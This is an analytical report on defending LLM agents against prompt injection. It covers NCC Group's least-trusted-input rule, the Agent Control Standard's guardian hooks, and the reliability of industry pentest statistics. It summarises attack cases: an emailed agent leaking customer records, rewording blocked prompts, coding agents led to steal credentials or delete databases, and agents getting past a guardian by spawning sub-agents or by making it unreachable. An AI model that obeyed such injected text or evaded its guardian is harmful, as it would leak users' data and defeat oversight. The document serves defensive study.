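Brauchler (2025), in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, reports that the team surveyed "dozens of AI applications" and exploited their most common risks. Guardrails are filters that look for hostile or forbidden content in what a model reads or writes. Many developers treated them as a primary security control, which made horizontal and vertical privilege escalation possible. A developer who relies on guardrails may connect the model to tools and data that would otherwise seem too dangerous.

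Brauchler's slides show results from three applications. In one, the testers ran their own code and reached an internal cloud environment. In another, which retrieved company documents, they obtained administrator and default passwords. In the third, they took control of administrators' sessions. CSO Online quotes Brauchler as saying the testers could get the passwords because the customer hadn't properly labelled its data by trust level and had given the AI access to data from the whole organisation.

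In the slides, Brauchler compares guardrails to web application firewalls, which screen traffic for known attacks. He imagines a history in which developers invented the firewall in 1991 and kept relying on it as websites grew more complex, instead of fixing the sites themselves.

NCC Group doesn't disclose how many applications it tested, when it tested them, which models they used or how it chose them for the survey. It also doesn't report how many had each weakness or relied on guardrails. It describes the products only in brief details like these, and the shopping and IT support agents in its articles are illustrations. Its customers had decided to pay for a test, so they may not be typical. The account is good evidence that experienced testers keep finding these faults, but it can't be used to estimate what share of applications have them.

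Another team at the conference described the same gap. Wagenseil (2025), in *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say*, reports a talk by the security firm Zenity, whose researchers had built a customer-service agent modelled on a real one. They emailed the agent and got it to return customer records without any human action. Zenity's Tamir Ishay Sharbat said that such agents often have filters on their input and output but none between the model and its tools. Microsoft, whose software ran the agent, blocked the prompts Zenity had used, but Zenity's Michael Bargury expected the same instructions to work if reworded.

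Both firms sell security services for AI, but their claim about where the filters sit is easy to check in any one product. The issue assistant and the Azure DevOps connector had similar gaps.

### The least trusted text sets the limit

An ordinary application assigns trust to accounts. A developer has more rights than a customer's administrator, who has more than an ordinary user, and these rights stay much the same throughout a session. A language model may read text from all three at once, along with text from a stranger. Brauchler's rule is to trust the model "exactly as much as the least trusted input it receives".

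If t(x) is the trust that the developers place in the writer of a text x, the rule for a model that has read n texts is:

t(model) = min{t(x₁), t(x₂), …, t(xₙ)}

The software should then withhold every tool that requires more trust than the least trusted writer has. The model may not always obey that writer, but nobody can reliably tell when it will, so the design has to be safe when it does.

The restriction also has to apply to any model that reads the first model's output. If one model summarises a hostile email and a second reads the summary, the second may also follow the attacker's instructions. The same applies to a "watchdog" model that checks text for attacks. According to Wagenseil, Rebecca Lynch and Rich Harang of Nvidia gave the same advice at Black Hat, where Harang said "once tainted, always untrusted".

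The minimum works only if the developers can rank everyone. Two customers of an online service may have equal status but different files, so neither is the less trusted. It is then more accurate to compare what each writer may do. If A(x) is the set of actions open to the writer of x, the model keeps only the actions that every writer could take:

A(x₁) ∩ A(x₂) ∩ … ∩ A(xₙ)

This seems to be the natural reading of "trust intersection", which Brauchler's slides mention without giving a formula. The rule would have blocked the Azure DevOps attack. The author of the hostile pull request couldn't open the second project, so the assistant couldn't have opened it either after reading the author's description.

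However, if the reviewer had opened the confidential wiki earlier in the same conversation, its text would already be in the model's context. Posting a comment would still leak it, even though the attacker was allowed to post comments. The software therefore has to track which private text the model has read, as well as who wrote the other text. Brauchler says that a model exposed to untrusted data should not be able to read sensitive resources or write to them.

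### How the patterns work

Brauchler gives names to several designs that apply the rule.

**Dynamic capability shifting** changes which tools the model can use as it reads new text. In one of Brauchler's examples, the model has functions for rebooting a server, buying a product and summarising a profile. All three could be available while the model has read only the developer's text. It should lose the reboot function once it reads an ordinary user's prompt, and the purchase function as well once it reads a profile that an attacker may have written. Ordinary code removes the functions, so the model can't override the change.

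**Trust binding** limits each tool call to the user's own rights. In pinning, the server attaches the user's identity to the call and never shows the authorisation mechanism to the model. In proxying, the server sends every operation through the user's signed-in session. Either version would fix Kroll's document assistant but not the Azure DevOps connector, which already acted with the reviewer's rights.

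**Trust tagging** labels all the application's data by how much the developers trust it, and the software uses the labels to decide which tools remain available to the model. A product review from the public might carry a label that prevents the model from resetting a password. Dynamic capability shifting depends on these labels whenever text comes from a database instead of directly from a person.

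**Input/output synchronisation** ensures that the action a person approves is the one the model takes. In the slides' example of a mismatch, a user approves a friend request but the assistant calls a function that transfers money. Wiz found the same kind of mismatch in coding assistants a year later. Underhill (2026), in *RSAC 2026*, an article based on an interview with Brauchler, instead describes the term as validating one agent's output before another agent uses it. The two meanings require different tests, so a report that recommends this control should state which meaning is intended.

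**Intent-based segmentation** splits the work according to what the user wants. The slides start with a badly designed assistant that can check the weather, buy products and delete accounts. The user asks about the weather, the weather service's reply includes an instruction to buy something, and the assistant has a tool for buying it.

In the repaired version, a trusted model reads the user's question and passes the job to a second model. The second model can check the weather, retrieve product reviews and call a third-party plugin, but it can't buy products, delete accounts or add friends. The user sees the answer, but the trusted model receives only a placeholder. Later the user asks for a raincoat. The second model reads product reviews and picks a coat, and the trusted model receives only the coat's identification number. When the user asks to buy it, the application requests confirmation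 for the coat with that number. A hostile review could still lead to a poor recommendation, but it couldn't start a purchase.

The coat's number can pass safely to the trusted model because it isn't free text. In its longer account of these designs, NCC Group allows numbers and choices from a fixed list to pass from an untrusted model to a trusted one, provided that ordinary code checks them. If a model did the checking, hostile text could cause it to pass an instruction along as a number.

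NCC Group also describes three ways to arrange a whole application. In the gatekeeper pattern, one instance of a model talks to the user and holds the sensitive tools, while another reads outside data and has few tools or none. Both instances can run on the same model, and NCC Group considers this pattern probably the easiest to build. An orchestration tree extends it to many specialised instances below a central one that never reads their output. A state machine moves the conversation between modes, each with its own tools, so an assistant in weather mode has no access to payroll.

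### Applying the rule to the mailbox assistant

Suppose the mailbox assistant answers mail as well as summarising it. It can read new messages, search the inbox and send mail, all with the owner's authority.

The owner asks what messages came in overnight. The model can use all three tools because it has so far read only the developer's instructions and the owner's question. It calls the tool that reads new messages. One message is from a stranger, so the software withdraws all three tools before showing the model that message.

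Leaving the reading and searching tools available would let the stranger's instructions determine which private messages the model reads next, even though those tools change nothing in the mailbox. The model can finish the summary without any of the tools, because the software has already fetched the new messages.

The owner then asks the assistant to tell a colleague that Tuesday is fine. The stranger's email is still in the conversation, so the assistant can't send anything. The software has to give the request to an instance of the model that has never read the email or the summary. Telling the original instance to ignore the email would not justify restoring its sending tool.

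| Stage | What the model has read | Tools it can use |
|---|---|---|
| The owner asks about new mail | Developer's instructions and owner's question | Read, search, send |
| The overnight messages arrive | The same, plus a stranger's email | None, but it can write the summary |
| The owner asks for a reply in the same conversation | The same, plus the summary and the new request | None |
| The software passes the request to a clean instance | Developer's instructions, owner's requests and a placeholder for the mail | Send, with approval, and requests to read or search whose results go to another instance |

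The clean instance can write "Tuesday is fine" because the owner supplied those words. If the owner asks it to answer the colleague's questions, some model has to read the colleague's email. An instance with no tools could draft the reply from that email alone. Ordinary code would set the recipient to the original sender, and the owner would approve the real address and text. If the email were hostile, the draft could reveal only what the attacker had already written, because the instance would have no access to the owner's other mail.

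A good reply often needs further information, such as the owner's calendar. NCC Group warns that a model which combines sensitive information, untrusted data and the ability to write is open to data theft. The developers could avoid this combination by having the drafting instance extract only a proposed date from the email. Code would check that it is a date, and the calendar would return only "free" or "busy". If the owner approved the reply, the sender of a hostile email could learn at most whether the owner is free on that date.

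The summary still carries some risk. If one instance reads all the overnight mail, a stranger's message can distort the summary of a bank's message. Giving each message its own instance would prevent this but would be somewhat slower. The software should also display the summary as plain text, since a link or image could leak private details.

An assessor can test the design by sending a harmless email to a test account and recording which tools the software offers the model before and after it reads the email. After the model has read it, the assessor should also request a withdrawn tool directly, because leaving a tool out of the model's list is not enough if the software would still run it on request.

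Finding every place where outside text gets in is harder. Brauchler recommends making a table with the application's data sources along one side and the places where model output goes along the other. Each cell records what an attacker who controls that source could do there. For example, if a public account description can influence a program that writes internal settings, that would count as excessive agency. Another exercise is to replace every model on the diagram with an attacker and see what that attacker could reach. Brauchler (2024) had already argued in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* that a model can be a threat actor as well as an asset and a control.

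### Objections and NCC Group's replies

The rule prevents some of the uses that make agents attractive. An owner might ask the mailbox assistant to deal with whatever people had requested overnight, but the rule forbids this because a stranger's text would determine the action. NCC Group concedes that state machines can reduce flexibility and frustrate users who can't see why a request fails. It recommends dividing the work among limited instances and passing safe types of data between them. This allows many requests with a predictable form, such as adding a date to a calendar, but not open-ended ones. For those, the developer has to accept the risk, ask the owner to approve each action or leave the feature out.

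NCC Group's *AI-Driven Zero Trust* (2026), a notice from March, advertises an event on how companies can apply such controls "without slowing innovation". The firm's technical article is more believable on this point.

Labelling is also difficult because real documents mix sources. A colleague's email may quote a customer, and a company wiki page may have ten editors. If a document takes the label of its least trusted contributor, even a little outside text can restrict the whole document. Suppose 5% of a company's documents contain some outside text and the assistant retrieves ten documents for each question. If the documents with outside text are spread at random, the assistant would retrieve at least one, and lose its sensitive tools, on about 40% of questions (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Staff would probably then ask the developers to relax the labels.

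Underhill reports that by April 2026, Brauchler accepted that companies may not be able to trace every piece of data to its exact origin and should instead assign trust relative to the context in which the model is working. This compromise is reasonable for a boundary such as the one between company staff and the public, where the software can usually identify which system the text came from. It is much less convincing within a company, where one employee may plant text to reach another's files. Coarse trust labels would mark both employees as trusted and miss the horizontal escalation that NCC Group says it keeps finding.

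Redesigning an existing product also costs money and introduces new weaknesses. NCC Group says that passing data between specialised instances can create continuing technical debt, meaning shortcuts that developers must later maintain or undo, and that complex state machines are hard to debug. The instance that talks to the user also becomes a single point of failure. If outside text reaches it by mistake, the attacker can again target one model with access to every tool. NCC Group says simplified versions of the design may be enough for some businesses. It sells security reviews, but its advice to have a trusted security partner check that the simplification is safe is sound.

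Brauchler calls filters defence in depth, a secondary layer that makes an attack harder, and objects only to using them as the boundary. Filters may deserve slightly more credit. NCC Group claims in its abstract that its designs "completely mitigate" natural-language injection, but in its own example a hostile review can still produce a false summary. The firm doesn't consider users to be at serious risk of prompt injection. However, a user who reads in a false summary that a supplier has changed bank accounts may believe it and send the money, without the assistant calling any tool. Restricting tools wouldn't prevent this, but a filter might catch the message.

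Filters can also tire people with false alarms. NCC Group's *Securing Agentic AI*, the firm's 2026 review of OpenClaw, found that scans using language models flagged detailed but legitimate instructions in the assistant's add-ons as prompt injection. The scans produced many false positives, which operators may soon start to ignore. Dropping the scans would also be risky, because the review found malicious add-ons that gave remote attackers command-line access to the server.

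The firm's position in 2026 is otherwise much the same as in 2025. Brauchler told Underhill that attention to guardrails had produced "security red herrings". He recommended "gated agents", which are specialised and sandboxed, and whose output is validated before it reaches anything more trusted. NCC Group has published no test of the same application before and after such a redesign. The argument for the rule is still strong, because an attacker can't use a tool that the software refuses to run. It is unclear how much useful work the redesigned products can still do, and customers would need to know that before paying for the change.

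### The Agent Control Standard

To withdraw tools partway through a task, a developer needs a place in the software to enforce that decision. Agent frameworks provide this in different ways, so a rule written for one may not work in another. The Agent Control Standard is meant to give them a common interface. It originated at Zenity, and version 0.1.0 became public on 27 May 2026. In September, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced that it had received the standard as a donation.

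The standard relies on hooks. Before an agent calls a tool, for example, its software pauses and describes the proposed call to a separate program called a guardian. The guardian can receive the tool's name, its arguments, the identity involved and earlier turns of the conversation (Fogel, 2026, *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*). It applies the company's policy and returns a verdict, which the agent's software must carry out.

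The May draft of the Agent Control Standard has a mandatory core and several optional parts. The core includes:

- a format for messages between the agent and the guardian
- 16 hooks, six of them compulsory, including those before and after a tool call
- five verdicts: allow, deny, modify, ask and defer
- a linked record of the session, in which each entry depends on the one before, so that later tampering shows
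- protection against someone resending an old message

The optional parts cover monitoring data, an inventory of the agent's models and tools, stronger signatures and the origin of each piece of data.

The part of the standard on origins is closest to NCC Group's rule. It records where a piece of data came from and what it was derived from, and a guardian can use these records to determine how much to trust the data. But a product can conform to the standard without this part. With only the core, a guardian could apply a crude version of the rule to the mailbox assistant. The hook after a tool call would notify the guardian that new mail had arrived, and the guardian could then deny every further request to read, search or send. It would need the optional origin records to distinguish a stranger's message from the owner's own notes.

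The standard specifies where a decision is made but not the policy for making it. Montenegro (2026), in *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization*, calls the use of hooks "architecturally correct" but notes that people authorise agents to pursue goals, not particular actions. If the owner asks the assistant to sort out a trip, the guardian can stop a payment but has no record of whether the owner meant to permit it. The guardian could use the ask verdict to put the question to the owner, but this would bring all the problems of approval dialogs.

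There is little evidence so far that companies have adopted the Agent Control Standard. Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, helped found the standard and says it is adopting it across its platform. OWASP's September announcement names no company that uses it. An early roadmap calls version 0.1 a public preview and leaves the sample guardian for version 1. Montenegro expects vendors to keep their own systems, since controlling the decision is part of what they sell. Microsoft released a separate Agent Control Specification six days after the standard's launch.

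Contributors to the standard's project have at least shown that the hooks can work with existing products. In June, bar-capsule (2026) proposed code in *Add adapters/ with Claude Code, Cursor, and NAT reference implementations* to connect a guardian to Claude Code, Cursor and Nvidia's agent toolkit. In a live test with Claude Code, the guardian allowed a harmless command and blocked a destructive one. The three vendors had not adopted the code as features of their products.

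A reviewer found serious faults in the first version. Its messages didn't match the standard's format, but the tests passed because the sample guardian made the same mistake. In the Claude Code and Cursor versions, an action went ahead if the guardian returned a verdict the code didn't recognise. An agent could also start another agent to act on its behalf without the guardian checking this step. The contributor rewrote much of the code in response, but the proposal was still open with changes requested.

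The rewrite also follows the standard's default of letting an action go ahead, and recording the lapse, when the guardian doesn't return a decision. That keeps an agent working when the guardian crashes, but an attacker who can make the guardian unreachable may remove the control. A company can choose to block actions instead. An assessor can find out which setting a product uses by disconnecting the guardian in a test environment and asking the agent to do something the policy forbids.

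## How common the findings are and how many get fixed

NCC Group says it keeps finding the same faults, but doesn't say what share of the applications it tests have them. Cobalt, which sells penetration tests through an online platform, publishes figures every year. They suggest that findings in AI applications are unusually serious and that customers leave most of the serious ones unfixed. Both conclusions are probably right to some degree, but the figures support them less firmly than Cobalt's publicity implies.

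### What Cobalt counted

In April 2026, Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* reported that 32% of findings in AI and language-model tests were high risk, compared with 12% across all its tests. Customers had fixed 38% of the high-risk AI findings, the lowest share for any type of test.

Cobalt exported records from its platform, removed details that could identify clients, and gave the records to the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, to analyse. The resulting *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (Cyentia Institute, 2026) covers more than 16,500 tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Using an outside firm makes calculation errors and selective comparisons less likely, but Cobalt's testers still found and rated the weaknesses, and all the organisations were Cobalt's customers. Neither Cobalt's announcement nor Cyentia's summary gives the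 number of AI tests, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for the 32% or the 38%.

The 32% is a share of findings, not of applications. Suppose a test of a website produces 25 findings, three of them high risk, and a test of a chatbot produces six, two of them high risk. The high-risk share is 12% for the website and 33% for the chatbot, although the chatbot has fewer high-risk findings. Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) describes AI applications as producing high-risk findings at 2.7 times the rate of conventional software. The data don't show that AI applications have 2.7 times as many high-risk findings per application, though readers could easily take it that way.

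The "one in five" in the announcement's title comes from a survey of 450 security professionals by another firm, Emerald Research. One in five said their organisation had experienced a language-model security incident in the past year, 18% were unsure and 19% preferred not to answer. The true share among these organisations could be anywhere from 20% to 57%. The survey measures what people know and will admit about their employers, so it can't be used to check the test results.

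### From 21% fixed to 38%

Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) reported that customers had fixed 21% of serious AI findings, and Cyentia presents the 38% as a rise from that figure. The 2025 report defines "serious" as high or critical risk. The 2026 announcement doesn't define "high-risk", the term it uses, but the term probably means the same thing.

The overlap between the periods is a bigger problem. The 2025 figure covers AI tests from 2022, when Cobalt began them, to early 2025. A five-year dataset published in 2026 presumably includes most of the same tests, so the 38% isn't a rate for the latest year. If the number of serious findings had doubled and customers had fixed no more of the older ones, they would have had to fix 55% of the new ones to bring the total to 38%. Customers may instead have fixed older findings. The overlap also makes it less surprising that the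 high-risk share was 32% in both years.

The share of findings fixed also depends on their age. Cyentia reports that the slowest tenth of organisations take 249 days to fix half of their high-risk findings. At that steady pace, a team would have fixed 22% of a batch after 90 days and 64% after a year. AI testing is newer than Cobalt's other work, so its findings are probably younger on average, and a smaller share would be fixed even if customers worked just as quickly.

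This could also explain an odd result in the 2025 report. Customers who fixed a serious AI finding took 19 days on average, the shortest time for any type of test. Cobalt plausibly thinks they fixed the easy problems and left the hard ones. The average would also be short if most findings were recent, because slower fixes wouldn't be finished yet. Comparing the share of findings fixed within 90 days of being reported, for each type of test, would show how much of the gap comes from the findings' age.

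The 38% is also not comparable with the 86% in the same 2026 announcement, which is the share of high-risk findings that a typical organisation fixes. If nine organisations each fix nine of their ten findings and a tenth fixes 20 of its 100, the typical organisation has fixed 90%, but customers as a whole have fixed only 53%. Cobalt (2025) provides a fairer comparison, reporting that customers had fixed 69% of serious findings across all tests and 21% of those in language-model tests. Differences in the age of the findings might explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

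### Whether customers have to wait for a better model

Gunter Ollmann, Cobalt's chief technology officer, attributes the low rate largely to problems in the models themselves, which customers often can't fix directly. Most companies rent their model and can't retrain it.

Cobalt's own list of common findings is hard to reconcile with this explanation. In its AI tests in 2024, 19.4% of findings were SQL injection, 14.5% insecure output handling, 11.5% prompt injection and 9.7% stored cross-site scripting, in which the application saves a hostile script and serves it to later visitors. Developers can fix all of these except prompt injection in their own code, and those three made up nearly 44% of findings. If serious findings had a similar mix, customers could, without changing a model, have fixed twice as many as the 21% they did fix. The list covers findings of every severity, so the mix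 among serious ones may have been different, but testers commonly rate SQL injection as serious.

Case studies in Cobalt's 2025 report also describe fixes that didn't require changing the model. In one, a financial company's analysis tool refused direct requests for restricted data, but a tester got it to reach the data through intermediate steps. Cobalt recommended redesigning the interaction, stricter sandboxing and narrower permissions for each tool. In another, a fraud-detection system revealed personal information and the structure of its database. The fix included limiting the model's access to the data fields it needed. Kroll's read-only database role is a similar fix that also required no change to the model.

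Ollmann's explanation fits a third case better. Testers got a student-facing AI tutor to discuss human reproduction, which was unsuitable for its audience. The harm was in the text, so narrower permissions would not have helped. Cobalt recommended input checks, output filters and a better system prompt. The customer could add all of these, but none would reliably stop the next attempt.

A finding that describes only the model's behaviour may also stay open after the developers have removed every tool that made it dangerous. Some of the 62% of findings still open in Cobalt's data may therefore be harmless by now. Some of the 38% that were fixed may also return with the next model update.

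Cobalt's 2025 report gives several other reasons for the low rate. Companies lack expertise, involve their security teams late, have small budgets or accept the risk to release a product sooner. These reasons seem at least as important as the limits of the model. Ollmann also advises companies to reduce the risk by blocking models' access to data, which they can do without waiting for the model's provider. Cobalt could largely settle which reasons matter more by publishing the share of each kind of finding that companies fix.

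### Kroll's 92%

In November 2024, Kroll put the share of assessments that found prompt injection at 92%. It rated 80% of these cases as high or medium risk but combined the two ratings, so the share that was high risk could be anything up to 80%.

Kroll doesn't say how many assessments it did, over what period, for what kinds of client or with which models. If it found prompt injection in 11 of 12 assessments, the true rate among similar applications could be as low as about 62%. If it found prompt injection in 460 of 500, the true rate would probably be between 89% and 94%. Kroll also doesn't say how many attempts its testers made or what they counted as success, so getting a chatbot to state a wrong sum and getting it to open another customer's file could both count.

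Kroll's 92% and Cobalt's 11.5% for prompt injection could both describe the same set of tests, because Kroll's figure is a share of tests and Cobalt's is a share of findings. If every test produced eight findings and 92% of tests included exactly one prompt injection, prompt injection would make up 11.5% of the findings. A company needs a figure like Kroll's to judge whether its own assistant is likely to have the weakness, though one like Cobalt's is more useful for planning how to divide repair work. Neither figure measures the chance that one hostile message will succeed.

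### How OWASP ranked the risks in 2026

OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications used to be based entirely on practitioners' judgement. For the edition published in August 2026, the project also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company that interviewed the project's co-chair Steve Wilson, automated classifiers were able to sort 6,639 of the records. The other 1,075, or 14%, had too little detail to sort and were not used in the ranking.

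The practitioners' vote counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one quarter. The project's leaders chose these weights so that one noisy year of data couldn't override the vote, but a wide gap between the two could still move an entry. Excessive agency, where an application has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs, rose from sixth place to third.

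Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a post by a company that sells application security tools, describes excessive agency as the entry on which the vote and the incidents agree most clearly, but it also says that sensitive information disclosure, in second place, is the only entry on which they agree fully. Either way, incidents as well as votes support the rise of excessive agency. The rise also fits the shift at many companies from deploying chatbots to deploying agents with tools.

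However, OWASP's list ranks risks only relative to each other. Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth even though OWASP widened the definition. Advait Patel, a security engineer whom ReversingLabs interviewed, says it fell because the risks above it became more urgent, not because output handling became safe. An assessor who tested only the top five risks would miss it, though it was the second most common finding in Cobalt's 2024 AI tests and let Quarkslab's assessors take over an administrator's session.

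A count of "incidents" that includes entries from a vulnerability database partly measures where researchers have been looking. Each entry records a flaw, which a researcher may have reported before anyone exploited it, as seems to have happened with the flaw in Cursor.

Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that he doubted excessive agency's ranking because AI systems need agency to find and repair their own weaknesses. That is a good reason to let a repair agent make repairs, but it doesn't justify letting a mailbox summariser send mail.

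### Why prompt injection is still first

Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have ranked below the top ten on incident counts alone. A weighted average of the two ranks would give it a score of at least 3.5 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11). An entry that came second on both measures would score 2 and finish ahead of it. OWASP therefore probably combined scores rather than ranks, which lets a very strong vote outweigh a weak incident record.

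OWASP attributes the small number of incidents to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) quotes OWASP as saying that teams "fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Strong defences can have this effect.

But a small risk would also produce few incidents. To tell whether strong defences or a small risk explains the low number, OWASP would need to know how many attacks people attempted and how many the defences stopped. The evidence from testing doesn't suggest strong defences. Kroll's assessors succeeded in nearly every assessment, although that was in 2024, and several of the products described earlier had no effective safeguard between a stranger's text and a powerful tool. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability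 to detect them.

Three other explanations seem at least as likely. First, many cases never reach a public database. A company that finds prompt injection in its own support assistant has no product for others to update, so it has little reason to publish anything. Vendors also sometimes reject reports, as Anthropic did with Wiz's.

Classification may hide other cases of prompt injection. If a hostile email makes an assistant leak a file, a classifier might label the record as information disclosure or excessive agency. IBM's attack on the GitHub issue assistant began with prompt injection, but a short database entry might mention only the faulty command filter. Classifying records this way would lower the count for prompt injection and raise the counts for its consequences.

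Attackers may also have mostly used easier methods so far, and practitioners may overrate prompt injection. Patel points out that the vote measures what practitioners worry about, while the incident data show what has caused harm. Misinformation had the opposite result, with a low vote but many incidents, and it rose only from ninth place to seventh. Practitioners may notice attacks more than ordinary errors.

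Missing and misclassified records probably explain more of the gap than good defences do, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this. The uncertainty affects the ranking more than the repairs. OWASP assumes that someone will eventually fool the model and recommends limiting what it can access, which is sensible whether prompt injection ranks first or eleventh.

### How quickly findings age

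Even a careful count goes out of date when models change. In August 2026, He, Chen and colleagues tested six coding agents on a project containing hostile files (*When Context Gets Root*, 2026). They first tried three older attack techniques, with 13 harmful goals that included stealing a credential and deleting a database. They allowed ten attempts per technique, and the agents could act without human approval.

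The older techniques succeeded in 16 of the 234 combinations of agent, technique and goal, and 14 of those successes were against Gemini CLI. None of the techniques worked against Claude Code, Codex or Kimi. Three of the agents offered automatic permission review, in which a second model approves or blocks each action. With this switched on, the older techniques achieved none of the goals.

An assessor who knew only these techniques could have tested Claude Code or Codex and reported nothing. An old finding based on one of them might also pass a retest because the agent had a newer model, even if the customer had repaired nothing. This may account for some of the rise in Cobalt's fixing rate, though Cobalt's figures don't show whether it does.

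He and colleagues then used a newer attack that exploits how the software around the model handles text. It achieved all 13 goals on all six agents, and again on all three agents with automatic review. The comparison slightly favours the newer attack, because the researchers adapted it to the agents and left the harmful code in plain view in every test. Earlier work had found that older techniques can succeed when the code is disguised.

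The results for the newer attack without automatic review also show how much depends on what one counts.

| Agent | Goals achieved | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 13 | 31.7% |
| Gemini CLI | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Qwen Code | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Kimi | 13 of 13 | 64.9% |
| OpenCode | 13 of 13 | 72.5% |
| Codex | 13 of 13 | 100% |

Claude Code resisted about two thirds of attempts and Codex resisted none, as the last column shows, although the agents look equally weak in the middle column. A figure for attack success means little without the number of attempts allowed. If each attempt on Claude Code had an independent 31.7% chance of success, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed at least once about 98% of the time. Claude Code would be a much harder target for someone who could try only once, or whose failures would alert the owner.

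Automatic review did not clearly change Claude Code's rate, which was 37.1% with review on. The agent's software had given the reviewer a misleading record of the user's requests, much as the dialogs in Wiz's tests misled people.

### Who gets tested and who does the counting

Like NCC Group's customers, Cobalt's and Kroll's chose to pay for a test, which could bias the results. AI applications may look worse than they are if companies pay to test their riskiest products, or better if companies that buy tests are more careful than those that don't. In Cobalt's 2025 survey, a third of respondents said their organisations weren't regularly testing their generative AI products, and no test statistics cover those products.

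Published case studies are even more selective. Security firms rarely write about an engagement that found nothing, so readers can't tell from the number of dramatic accounts how often engagements produce dramatic findings.

Most of the organisations that count these findings have something to sell. Cobalt and Kroll sell tests. Constantin (2026) points out in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* that Wilson, who co-led OWASP's list, is also chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam. The OWASP GenAI Security Project is nonprofit, but it announced F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo as new sponsors alongside the list, and security vendors benefit when companies worry about the risks on it.

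Such interests seem to affect how the sellers present the figures, though they don't make the figures false. Cobalt's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2025) applied the 21% to flaws in generative AI applications generally, although that figure covered only serious flaws. Cobalt's 2026 report claims that two serious AI vulnerabilities remain open for every one fixed, but at a fixing rate of 38%, the number is about 1.6.

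The most common finding in Cobalt's AI tests was SQL injection, a weakness that web testers have looked for since long before language models. Cobalt tells customers to treat AI testing as a separate discipline, so this result works against its interest as a seller and deserves more trust.

Testing firms could make their statistics much more useful without identifying any client. Each year, they could publish the number of AI applications tested and the share in which an assessor caused an unauthorised action, not just an odd reply. They could also give the number of attempts, the models involved and the share of findings fixed within 90 days, with permission faults counted separately from model behaviour. Cobalt records findings and repairs on its platform, so it could probably produce much of this from data it already has.
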